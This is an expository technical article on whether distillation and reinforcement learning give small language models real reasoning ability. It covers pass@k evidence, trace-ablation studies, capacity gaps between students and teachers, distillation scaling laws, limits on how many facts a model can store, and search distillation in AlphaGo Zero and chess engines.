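Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesized that so few examples were enough because the model had already seen large amounts of reasoning during pretraining on trillions of tokens, and fine-tuning merely activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same experiment, says more firmly that the result reveals an ability latent in the pretrained weights. But the experiment shows only that the model needed little new information, not that it could already solve those problems. When Muennighoff and colleagues let the original model answer each question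 up to 64 times and took the most common answer, it still did worse than the fine-tuned model. A majority vote can miss latent ability, though, because a model that finds the right answer one time in ten will usually give some wrong answer more often.

### Reliability and range

A gentler test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

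$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is. Pass@k for a large $k$ measures its range, meaning which problems it can solve at all.

Training can make a model more reliable on some problems while narrowing the range of problems it solves. Suppose a model solves each of two hard problems, A and B, 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raises its success rate on A to 60%, but the habits that work for A displace the unusual approach that B needs, and success on B falls to 0.01%.

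| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 before | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| pass@1 after | 60% | 0.01% | 30% |
| pass@256 before | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| pass@256 after | 100% | 2.5% | 51% |

The model now looks thirty times better on a normal benchmark. But with 256 attempts, it could already solve problem A almost every time, so it had little room to improve on A and could get much worse on B.

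Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
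| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model was almost three times as likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but it solved about 43 fewer problems within 256 attempts than it had before training. Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later. The evidence that training doesn't raise pass@256 is stronger than the evidence that training lowers it. When the researchers compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, three left pass@256 on these problems very slightly above its starting value, and none raised it by as much as a point.

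The same crossover appeared in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. On AIME 2024, the 7B model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of the 30 problems in repeated attempts. The base model solved those 19 and four more.

The scoring rule suggests a reason. Because a question teaches the model nothing when every attempt fails, training mostly strengthens what already works.

Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses, as many as the attempts the researchers sampled, would include the right answer 64% of the time. The researchers therefore removed the problems that looked easy to guess and read the successful solutions to the hardest ones that remained. In five of the six clear cases, the base model had produced at least one sound solution. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a program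 is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models trained from it, one by reinforcement learning and the other, DeepSeek's 7B student, by distillation. The distilled student scored well above the base model at every $k$ they tried. It could solve problems that the base model missed even in many attempts, as the transfer reading predicts. A teacher's trace can show a student an approach it would almost never try by itself.

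This evidence for transfer comes from one student and one base model. The student also writes long traces, so each of its attempts probably used far more computation than an attempt by the base model. Still, the evidence is compatible with the results from 800 traces. DeepSeek's student learned from a thousand times as many, and training on a small set could bring out ability the model already has, while training on a very large one adds new ability.

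### When does reinforcement learning add ability?

If reinforcement learning only strengthens abilities a model learned in pretraining, a small model needs a teacher to gain new ones. Several researchers dispute this premise, which is hard to test on commercial models because outsiders don't know what the pretraining data contained and so can't tell which problems were new to the models.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by creating their own models and training data. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic word problems that each took 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty bands, and tested them on problems with up to 20 operations.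 A solution counted only if every step and the answer were correct, which ruled out lucky guesses.

On problems of the length seen in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, slightly beyond the pretraining range, raised pass@128 both on problems of that length and on those with 15 to 20 operations, with gains of up to 42 points. Training on problems far beyond the pretraining range did not help in the same way, because the model almost never solved one and so earned almost no reward.

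In a second experiment, the researchers varied how often a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, appeared in the pretraining data. When simple problems in that setting made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning could not teach the model to handle the setting. When they made up 1%, the model learned to solve even problems with 20 operations. Reinforcement learning could combine steps into longer solutions only when the model had already learned those steps in pretraining.

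Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides of the dispute studied problems of different difficulty. Pretraining already covers ordinary mathematics and programming well, so reinforcement learning has little to add there. This does not fully explain the earlier result, because Qwen2.5-7B failed 31% of the competition problems even in 256 attempts and so had plenty of room to improve. Yue and colleagues did not choose training problems just beyond the model's reach, which may be why they saw no improvement. Their runs were also short, at 450 steps, and they left open whether much longer training would change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model when it follows a curriculum, a planned order of training problems.

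### What can a student finish before distillation?

Another way to look for existing ability is to give the student the start of a solution and see whether it can finish it. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 correct solutions, testing the students before distillation. Each student saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a solution and wrote four continuations from each point. A 0.6B model reached the right answer 71.0% of the time, a 1.7B model 85.5% and a 4B model 91.9%.

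These figures are high, but they do not show how often each student would have succeeded without help, and a solution that is three quarters complete leaves little to do. The pattern of failures is more informative. The researchers divided the solutions into a robust group, which the 0.6B model could usually complete, and a fragile group, which it often could not. The gap between its success rates on the two groups was 66 points when it saw a quarter of the solution and 23 points when it saw three quarters. The small model could often finish the fragile solutions once it had seen the crucial steps, but it could not find those steps itself.

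The researchers also trained four students to match the probabilities of somewhat larger teachers, using grade-school maths problems. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the 0.6B student rose from 21.2% to 25.5% and the 1.7B student from 36.8% to 39.4%. The 4B student stayed at 48.0%, and the 8B student fell by a point. Li, Guo and colleagues infer that this kind of distillation helps most when a student cannot yet follow many correct solutions. But the comparison is flawed because they updated all the weights of the two small students and, to save memory, only a small set of added weights in the two large ones. The larger students may also have had little to learn from grade-school problems.

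### Style, structure and content

The suspicion that students merely imitate their teachers dates from 2023, when many developers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's replies. Gudibande and colleagues tested such models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident style, and human raters often judged their replies to be as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had not learned its knowledge, and automatic tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that their training data did not cover well.

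A reasoning trace shows a student model the steps of a calculation, while a polished reply mostly shows the result. With the move to traces, researchers also began to judge student models by checking their answers to hard problems, such as those on AIME. A model that only sounded like R1 would fail that test, even if it could fool a hurried reader.

A student may still copy some features of a trace and ignore others. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested which features matter. They took 4,618 correct traces written by Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, altered them in various ways and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. For the wrong-answer version, they instead used a similar number of traces that ended in a mistake. The scores are averages over four maths benchmarks.

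| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| All reasoning deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5% |

The student model got better at mathematics after training on thousands of traces in which random digits had made the arithmetic false. It can't have learned its arithmetic from those traces, so it must have relied on what it had learned earlier. But when every digit was randomised, its average score fell to 2.7%.

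The order of the steps mattered much more. Shuffling them removed most of the gain, because checks no longer followed the claims they tested and changes of approach no longer followed dead ends. The student seems to have learned when to check, when to give up on an idea and what to try next, while using mathematics it already had.

Deleting two thirds of the steps produced a student that did little more than imitate the look of reasoning. It used words such as "wait" 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but scored slightly lower.

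Li, Cao and colleagues also got similar results by training less than 5% as many parameters as the model contains. That suggests a modest change to how the model uses its knowledge, as the elicitation reading predicts. The results from training on traces with wrong answers are weaker evidence for that reading, because the reasoning in a long attempt can be sound until a late mistake. The students here also had 32 billion parameters and were already good at arithmetic. A weaker student would have less knowledge to fall back on, so training on false arithmetic might harm it more.

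### Do the gains carry over to other kinds of problem?

A student that has learned to reason should improve on problems unlike those in its training set. Li, Kong and colleagues tested this in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher grades each word. Most of their students were models that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. In the main experiments, they trained the 1.5B and 7B versions further on English maths problems, then tested them on Chinese maths problems, on chains of problems in which one answer feeds into the next problem, and on programming and science.

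The difficulty of the training problems hardly affected final accuracy. The researchers built three sets of 25,000 problems: ones the teacher solved in all four attempts, ones it never solved, and a random selection. All three led to nearly the same result. Sorting problems by the student's success instead of the teacher's also made little difference.

| Training problems | 1.5B student | 7B student |
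|---|---|---|
| All | 41.4% | 52.4% |
| Only those the student failed every time | 41.4% | 52.1% |
| Only those it solved every time | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| All except those it solved every time | 42.0% | 52.8% |

The scores are averages over six English maths benchmarks. Evidently the student was learning how the teacher chooses its next step rather than the answers, because a teacher that never solves a problem can't supply the answer. The student could learn how the teacher chooses steps from easy, hard and even unsolved problems.

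The gains spread further when teacher and student came from the same base model. For the 7B student, the related teacher was Polaris-7B, which other researchers had made by giving the same kind of network more reinforcement learning. The unrelated teacher, Light-R1-14B, was larger and scored higher on its own, but Polaris produced a much better student. Training on English maths with Polaris as teacher brought the student close to Polaris's level on Chinese maths, chained problems and programming. With Light-R1-14B, the student improved mostly on the kind of problem used in training, and barely at all on chained problems.

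In another experiment, the 7B student learned from both teachers at once. Light-R1-14B graded its maths, while Polaris graded only science and instruction-following. The larger the share of maths problems, the worse the student became at maths. Polaris, a strong maths model that solved 62.5% of AIME 2026, improved the student's maths without grading any maths problems.

A teacher's weaknesses pass to the student in the same way. A related 1.5B teacher, JustRL, was good at maths but worse at science than the student. The student's science score fell below its starting point after training with JustRL, even when all the training problems were mathematical.

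The broad gains in these experiments came from teachers that were the same size as the student and were further-trained versions of nearly the same network. Larger, unrelated teachers produced narrower gains, so the experiments don't show that a large model's reasoning transfers broadly to a small one. Li, Kong and colleagues measured how far each teacher and student agreed on the 16 most likely next words. Agreement began higher for related pairs and rose during training, while for unrelated pairs it stayed flat or fell. With a related teacher, the student was moving towards a slightly different version of itself, which is close to elicitation.

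The kinds of problem in the test were also new only to this round of distillation, since the network's pretraining had almost certainly included Chinese text, computer code and science. Zhang and colleagues' artificial problems come closer to real novelty, but that study tested reinforcement learning, not distillation.

### Where the ability came from

The size of the training sets gives a rough idea of how much the traces could have taught. Ye and colleagues used 800 traces of at most 16,384 tokens each, or at most 13 million tokens in total. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, and even one trillion is more than 76,000 times as many. A set as small as theirs can't contain the algebra, number theory and geometry needed for AIME, so the student must have learned most of it in pretraining.

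Such a result shows that a small pretrained model can have the ability to solve hard problems, but not that the traces contain that ability or that distillation compressed it into the student. The claim that reasoning fits in fewer parameters still holds, because the student has the same number of parameters whether it gained the ability in pretraining or in distillation. But the small amount of compute that distillation uses is misleading unless the compute for pretraining the student is also counted. With the same 800 traces and number of parameters, a model with weaker pretraining scored only 9.2% on AIME.

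Pretraining may also include some distillation. If the pretraining text contains solutions written by larger models, then part of the student's apparent latent ability came from those models.

One pass through the training samples for DeepSeek's students covered about 4.3 billion tokens, more than 300 times the most the 800 traces could contain. The students could learn many more new methods from that much data, and one of them extended the range of problems it could solve in the pass@k comparison.

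## How small can the student be?

Students with 3 billion parameters or fewer often learn less from long reasoning traces than from short ones, and the smallest sometimes learn more from a weak teacher than from a strong one. Researchers disagree about how much this capacity gap between student and teacher matters in practice. The limit on facts is firmer, because a network can store only a few bits per parameter, and better training has so far done little to increase how much small models retain.

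### Long traces and strong teachers

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten students with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The problems came from the 7,500 in the training set of MATH, a collection of competition-style questions. One comparison used long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, full of checks and changes of approach, and short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The other used solutions from a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and a small one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The researchers kept only problems that both teachers in a pair had solved, so the students in each comparison saw different reasoning about the same questions. The scores below are averages over five maths benchmarks.

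| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
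| Qwen 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

All five students with 3B parameters or fewer did better on short traces, and all five larger ones did better on long traces. The pattern for teacher size is weaker. Only the three smallest students did better with the small teacher, and both 3B students did slightly better with the large one. Some of these differences are tiny. AIME makes up a fifth of the average, so one of its 30 problems changes a student's average by 0.7 points.

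The small students seem to have copied the length of the long traces without learning when to stop. After training on long traces, the Qwen 3B student wrote 3,385 tokens per answer, compared with 576 after training on short ones, and scored three points lower. In one example it repeated the same thoughts until it reached the output limit. The test procedure may have made the repetition worse, because the students always chose the most likely next token, which encourages loops.

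Training on long traces hurt a 1.5B model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics much less than it hurt the general 1.5B model, so size is not the only cause. Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small students lack knowledge of the subject as well as capacity. Small networks can also learn more than these results show. None of the study's 3B students solved more than 10% of AIME 2024, but DeepSeek's maths-specialised 1.5B student, trained on far more traces, solved 28.9%.

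To remedy this, Li, Yue and colleagues proposed training on a mix of one part long traces to four parts short ones. The Qwen 3B student scored 45.9% with this mix, up from 43.4% with short traces alone, and its answers were about 1,249 tokens long. Mixing the large and small teachers' solutions in the same ratio gave 45.8%, six points more than either teacher's solutions alone.

### Did distillation help these students at all?

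Kajitsuka and colleagues noticed that the study compared students only with each other, not with the same models before distillation. They repeated the Qwen experiments with the published code and data and added the missing pre-distillation scores. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse, so the original comparison had mostly measured which traces did less damage.

Alibaba had already instruction-tuned the students, and about 5,000 more solutions to MATH problems evidently added little. It is less clear why they made the students worse. Training with fewer updates to the weights did less damage, which suggests that the fine-tuning overwrote some of what the models already did well.

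There is the same reason to doubt that the mixture of data helps. The mixed runs processed 20 examples per update and the ordinary runs only two, so the mixed runs made a tenth as many updates. When Kajitsuka and colleagues gave ordinary distillation from the large teacher the same number of updates as the mixture, it did as well or better. They checked this with a 7B student on one benchmark, so the mixture might still help the 3B students for which Li, Yue and colleagues reported their main gains.

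A more useful test uses tasks that the small model does badly and the teacher does well, since there is little reason to distill otherwise. Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles such as closing brackets, sorting words and tracking objects as people swap them. On each task, the candidate teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average. Each teacher contributed every problem it had solved, including those the other teacher had missed. The table shows the results averaged over the 15 tasks.

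| Student | Before | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short traces (32B teacher) | Long traces (QwQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| 1.5B | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| 3B | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| 7B | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

The first column covers all the examples and the others only the test examples, but the gains are far too large for that to matter. Distillation doubled the scores of the two smallest students. The weaker teacher was better only for the 0.5B student, by 4.4 points, and the 72B teacher was about two points better for all the others. Long traces had a small advantage at every size, even 0.5B, which is the opposite of what Li, Yue and colleagues found in mathematics.

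Individual tasks vary more. Kajitsuka and colleagues looked for a capacity gap, where the weaker teacher produces better results with the smallest students but loses its lead as the students grow. Among the tasks where distillation reliably helped, they found one in 8 of 11 when they compared teacher sizes and in 2 of 10 when they compared trace lengths. But most tasks had only 100 test questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of five points, and most results come from a single training run. The researchers repeated four tasks with three random seeds and found no robust capacity gap, but they had found no clear gap on those tasks originally, so the eight tasks that did show one still need repeating.

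When one teacher was much better than the other, its students usually did at least as well as the other's. On the bracket task, the 72B teacher solved 61.2% of problems and the 14B teacher 31.6%. Over three runs, the 1.5B student averaged 49.7% when trained on the 72B teacher's solutions and 13.0% when trained on the 14B teacher's. The stronger teacher helped mainly by supplying more correct solutions, 90 against 49. When the training data was limited to the 44 problems both teachers had solved, the gap between their students, averaged over the four student sizes, shrank from 18.5 points to 3.3.

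Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore advise checking first that distillation improves the student, and then choosing the stronger teacher if the gap between teachers is large. The evidence for the second step comes mainly from two tasks, brackets and word sorting. The puzzles are also much narrower than competition mathematics, and no student trained on more than 150 examples of any of them.

### Adapting the teacher to the student

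Another response to the capacity gap is to change the teacher. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TeacherGRPO*, trained a 3B teacher to write reasoning that a 0.5B student could follow more easily. In their first attempt, they trained the teacher only to match the student's probabilities. This helped briefly, but the teacher then picked up the student's mistakes, and its accuracy on questions about dates fell from about 59% to 44%.

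They switched to reinforcement learning with three rewards. The first rewarded the teacher for a correct answer, and the second for choosing words to which the student also assigned high probability. The second reward at first gave most weight to the places where the two models' predictions differed most. The third penalised length, mainly in steps where both models were confident. The teacher kept its accuracy. On four benchmarks of dates, science and common sense, the student averaged 33.1% before distillation, 39.2% after learning from the original teacher and 45.5% after learning from the adapted one.

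That is a real gain, but the adapted teacher averaged 69.4%, so the student was still 24 points behind. Part of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. On StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, the student scored only 44.5% even after the best training. Guessing would score about 50%, so the student probably often failed to give a usable answer. The teacher was only six times the student's size, so it is unclear whether the method would work with a teacher like R1.

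### A scaling law for distillation

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the capacity gap over a much wider range of models. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of ordinary web text. The students learned by matching the teacher's full probabilities. The measure of success was cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$ over the words of an unseen text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A lower loss is better.

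For ordinary training without a teacher, the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens follows

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $E$ is the unpredictability of the text itself and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. With unlimited data the $B$ term disappears, but the $A$ term remains. A network of a given size therefore has a lowest possible loss under this kind of training. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation with the best possible teacher approaches the same floor and doesn't go below it.

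A distilled student's loss $L_S$ depends on the teacher's loss $L_T$, the student's size $N_S$ and the number of tokens $D_S$ it trains on:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A'}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B'}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

Here $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the other letters are again fitted constants. The formula predicted the measured losses to within about 1%.

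The second term is the student's shortfall, the part of the teacher's behaviour that it fails to match. It shrinks as the student grows or trains for longer, but increases as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Suppose the shortfall is 0.10 with a teacher whose loss is 2.5, 0.15 with a teacher at 2.4 and 0.30 with a teacher at 2.3. The student's loss is then 2.60, 2.55 and 2.60, so the middle teacher is the best for this student and the third is too strong.

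The formula doesn't include the teacher's size, so a small, well-trained teacher and a large, briefly trained one with the same loss produce equally good students. The capacity gap is therefore a difference in how well the teacher and student can learn, and a difference in parameter count is only one possible cause. The ideal teacher also gets stronger as the student grows, which agrees with the fine-tuning results for students of different sizes. Some students ended with a lower loss than their teachers, which the formula can only approximate because its second term is always positive.

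Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation is a better use of computation than ordinary training only when the student's training budget is below a threshold and the teacher already exists or has other uses. The threshold rises with the student's size, so a smaller student sooner reaches the point where it would learn as much from plain text.

The cost of the teacher explains the second condition. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and running a finished model takes about 2. Consider a student with 1 billion parameters that learns from 100 billion tokens, and a teacher with 7 billion parameters that first trains on 140 billion:

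| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 0.6 × 10²¹ |
| Running the teacher on the student's tokens | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| Training the teacher | 5.9 × 10²¹ |

The total is 13 times the computation needed to train the student alone. With that much computation, the student could have trained on 1.3 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Busbridge and colleagues found that someone who needs only one student, and has no teacher yet, is always better off training the student directly.

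These results apply to predicting web text. A reasoning student learns from a few billion tokens of selected solutions after pretraining, and its users care about correct answers. We therefore can't use the formula to determine whether R1 is too strong a teacher for a 1.5B model. But it shows that a teacher can be too strong even with a great deal of training data, so the effect is not just an artifact of small fine-tuning experiments.

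### How many facts fit?

A model has to store a fact such as the year a particular bridge opened, because no rule yields it, but it can work out a procedure's results when it needs them. For example, there are 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers, and storing them as separate facts would take about 20 bits each, or 16 million bits in all. Long multiplication gives the same answers from a hundred single-digit products and a rule for carrying, though it takes more steps.

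Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a network can hold. They invented people and trained models on short biographies that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because they drew these details at random, they knew exactly how much information each biography contained. For example, there were 67,200 possible birth dates, so a birth date contains $\log_2 67{,}200 \approx 16$ bits. Together, the details came to about 47 bits per person.

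The models stored about 2 bits per parameter across all the model and data variations tested, provided that each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, they stored 1 bit per parameter. The models could use these facts, for instance to answer a question about someone's birthday.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used a different measurement and got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random sequences of tokens, which have no patterns to learn, and calculated how much better than chance each model could predict the sequences it had seen. This counts everything a model memorized, whether or not it could use it to answer a question. Their models had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to a 1.5B model means extrapolating by a factor of 75.

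| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Total for a 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 3.6 | 5.4 billion bits (675 MB) |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 3.0 billion bits (375 MB) |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 1.5 billion bits (188 MB) |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, weights then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 1.05 billion bits (131 MB) |

At 2 bits per parameter, a 1.5B model could store 3 billion bits, enough for the biographies of about 60 million invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and textbooks contain up to 14 billion bits of knowledge, nearly five times as much. Real models also waste capacity on useless text. When such text made up seven eighths of the training data, and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored a twentieth as many useful facts as they did without it. Marking the useful text with a special token cut that loss from a factor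 of twenty to a factor of two, so preparing data carefully can matter as much as a tenfold change in model size.

Nobody has a comparable figure for reasoning, because the bits in a habit such as checking a result or trying a simpler case first are much harder to count. But Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, and only then began to learn patterns that carried over to new text. Limited capacity may therefore lead a model to learn general methods at the expense of particular facts.

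### A small core that looks things up

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has argued that today's models are large because pretraining wastes space by rewarding them for memorising the internet, when people mostly want them to think. Ordinary text mixes examples of thinking with facts, so Karpathy expects models to grow before they can shrink. Large models would rewrite the training data into a better form, the next generation would improve it again, and eventually a model the size of GPT-2, whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, would reason very well. It would not remember all of its chemistry perfectly, but it could look up what it needed.

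If this is right, small models should catch up on reasoning over the years but not on facts. Bojie Li (2026) provides a good test in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. He wrote 1,400 questions that reasoning alone can't answer, about facts such as the founding years of obscure institutions and the specialities of little-known computer scientists. Among 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points to the score. He then estimated how scores change from month to month among models of the same size, both on his questions and on standard benchmarks.

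| Test | Models | Fit with size ($R^2$) | Change per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's obscure facts | 93 | 0.910 | +0.09 points |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 10 | 0.904 | +0.03 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 30 | 0.705 | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 25 | 0.689 | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 30 | 0.520 | +1.99 |

At a fixed model size, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 24 points a year, while recall of obscure facts hardly changed. Reasoning at length also did little for recall, raising scores on Li's questions by only 2.3 points on average across 30 models that can run with or without it.

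Li's scores fit model size closely partly because of his method. He sorted the questions by whether successively larger models could answer them and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. That favours questions on which size helps. But SimpleQA, which other researchers wrote without this filter, shows the same pattern, though in only ten models. The rise on GPQA may also partly reflect companies training for well-known benchmarks.

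DeepSeek's small students scored poorly on GPQA Diamond, and much of that deficit probably came from their training rather than a lack of stored facts. Models of the same size have since improved quickly on the test without remembering more obscure facts.

On Li's trend, a 4B model would score about 35 points lower than a 671B model on obscure facts. But on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, the 8B student that DeepSeek distilled in May 2025 outscored the original R1, which has 671B parameters. R1 is a mixture of experts, and Li found that recall in such models depends more on the total number of parameters than on the number used for each token. A mixture of experts can therefore store many facts without much computation per token, provided there is enough memory to hold all its parameters.

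The evidence supports Karpathy's distinction between facts and reasoning, but gives weaker support to the claim that models must grow first. The best small reasoners learned from larger models, which shows that large teachers are useful, but nobody has ruled out that people could have prepared equally good data without them.

Looking things up may also replace less knowledge than Karpathy hopes. A search engine can supply the year a bridge opened because the question contains the words to search for. A geometry problem rarely names the theorem that solves it, and a model that has never learned the theorem won't have the words to search for it. The maths-specialised 1.5B model had no more parameters than its general counterpart but learned more from a strong teacher, probably because it had already learned more mathematics. A small core for reasoning would have to keep this knowledge, which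 takes up a still unknown number of parameters.

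## Can a game-playing network absorb what search finds?

A network trained on the results of search can play chess at grandmaster level against humans without searching, but search still makes such networks much stronger. Board games show this more clearly than language does, because researchers can switch off the search and let the network play its first choice. When a language model reasons, the same network writes both the reasoning steps and the answer, so the two are harder to measure separately.

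### Elo ratings

Researchers compare game players by Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

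Only differences between Elo ratings matter, so ratings from separate tournaments are not comparable. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) points out that Elo also assumes strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where ratings don't help predict who wins. Estimates of very large rating gaps are also imprecise, because the weaker player hardly ever wins.

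### How search produces the training target

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned through the same loop as AlphaZero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its search as a series of simulations, 1,600 for each move during training. Each simulation has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly picks the move $a$ with the highest value of $Q(a) + U(a)$, until it reaches a position it has not examined before.
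2. The network evaluates that position once, which gives move probabilities and a value estimate $v$.
3. The program includes $v$ in the average result of every move along the path and adds one to each move's visit count.

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result so far after move $a$, and $U(a)$ is a bonus for moves that the policy rates highly or the search has neglected. Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradient Search*, use a common form of the bonus:

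$$U(a) = b\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+N(a)}$$

$P(a)$ is the policy's probability for move $a$, $N(a)$ is the move's visit count, $n$ is the total visit count, and $b$ sets how much the search explores.

Suppose the policy gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that 100 simulations visit them 10, 70 and 20 times. With $b = 1$, average results like these would produce such counts:

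| Move | Policy | Visits | Average result $Q$ | Bonus $U$ | $Q+U$ | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

The totals are nearly equal because the search always visits the move with the highest total next, and each visit shrinks that move's bonus. The policy gave move A the highest probability, but the move led to poor positions, so the search rarely visited it.

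Training towards these visit shares pushes A's score down (0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4), pushes B's up (+0.4) and leaves C's unchanged. When a similar position comes up, the search starts out favouring B and can use its simulations to explore what follows B.

One update doesn't move the policy fully to the target, because the same weights also determine the policy in every other position. The final version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself, and its training batches contained about 6.3 billion positions in total.

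### Playing strength without search

With five seconds of search per move, the final AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. The bare network, which played the move with the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

Yet the bare network, using one forward pass per move, was only 89 points behind AlphaGo Fan, the earlier version that beat the European Go champion in 2015. AlphaGo Fan used a large search and ran on 176 GPUs in this comparison.

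The gap is smaller in chess. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included the networks of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, with and without search. Anthony and colleagues used their own version of AlphaZero to make the same comparison for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

| Program and game | Search per move | Points that search adds | Bare network's expected score against the full program |
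|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 5 seconds | 2,130 | under 0.001% |
| AlphaZero, chess | 400 simulations | 693 | 2% |
| Leela Chess Zero, chess | 400 simulations | 566 | 4% |
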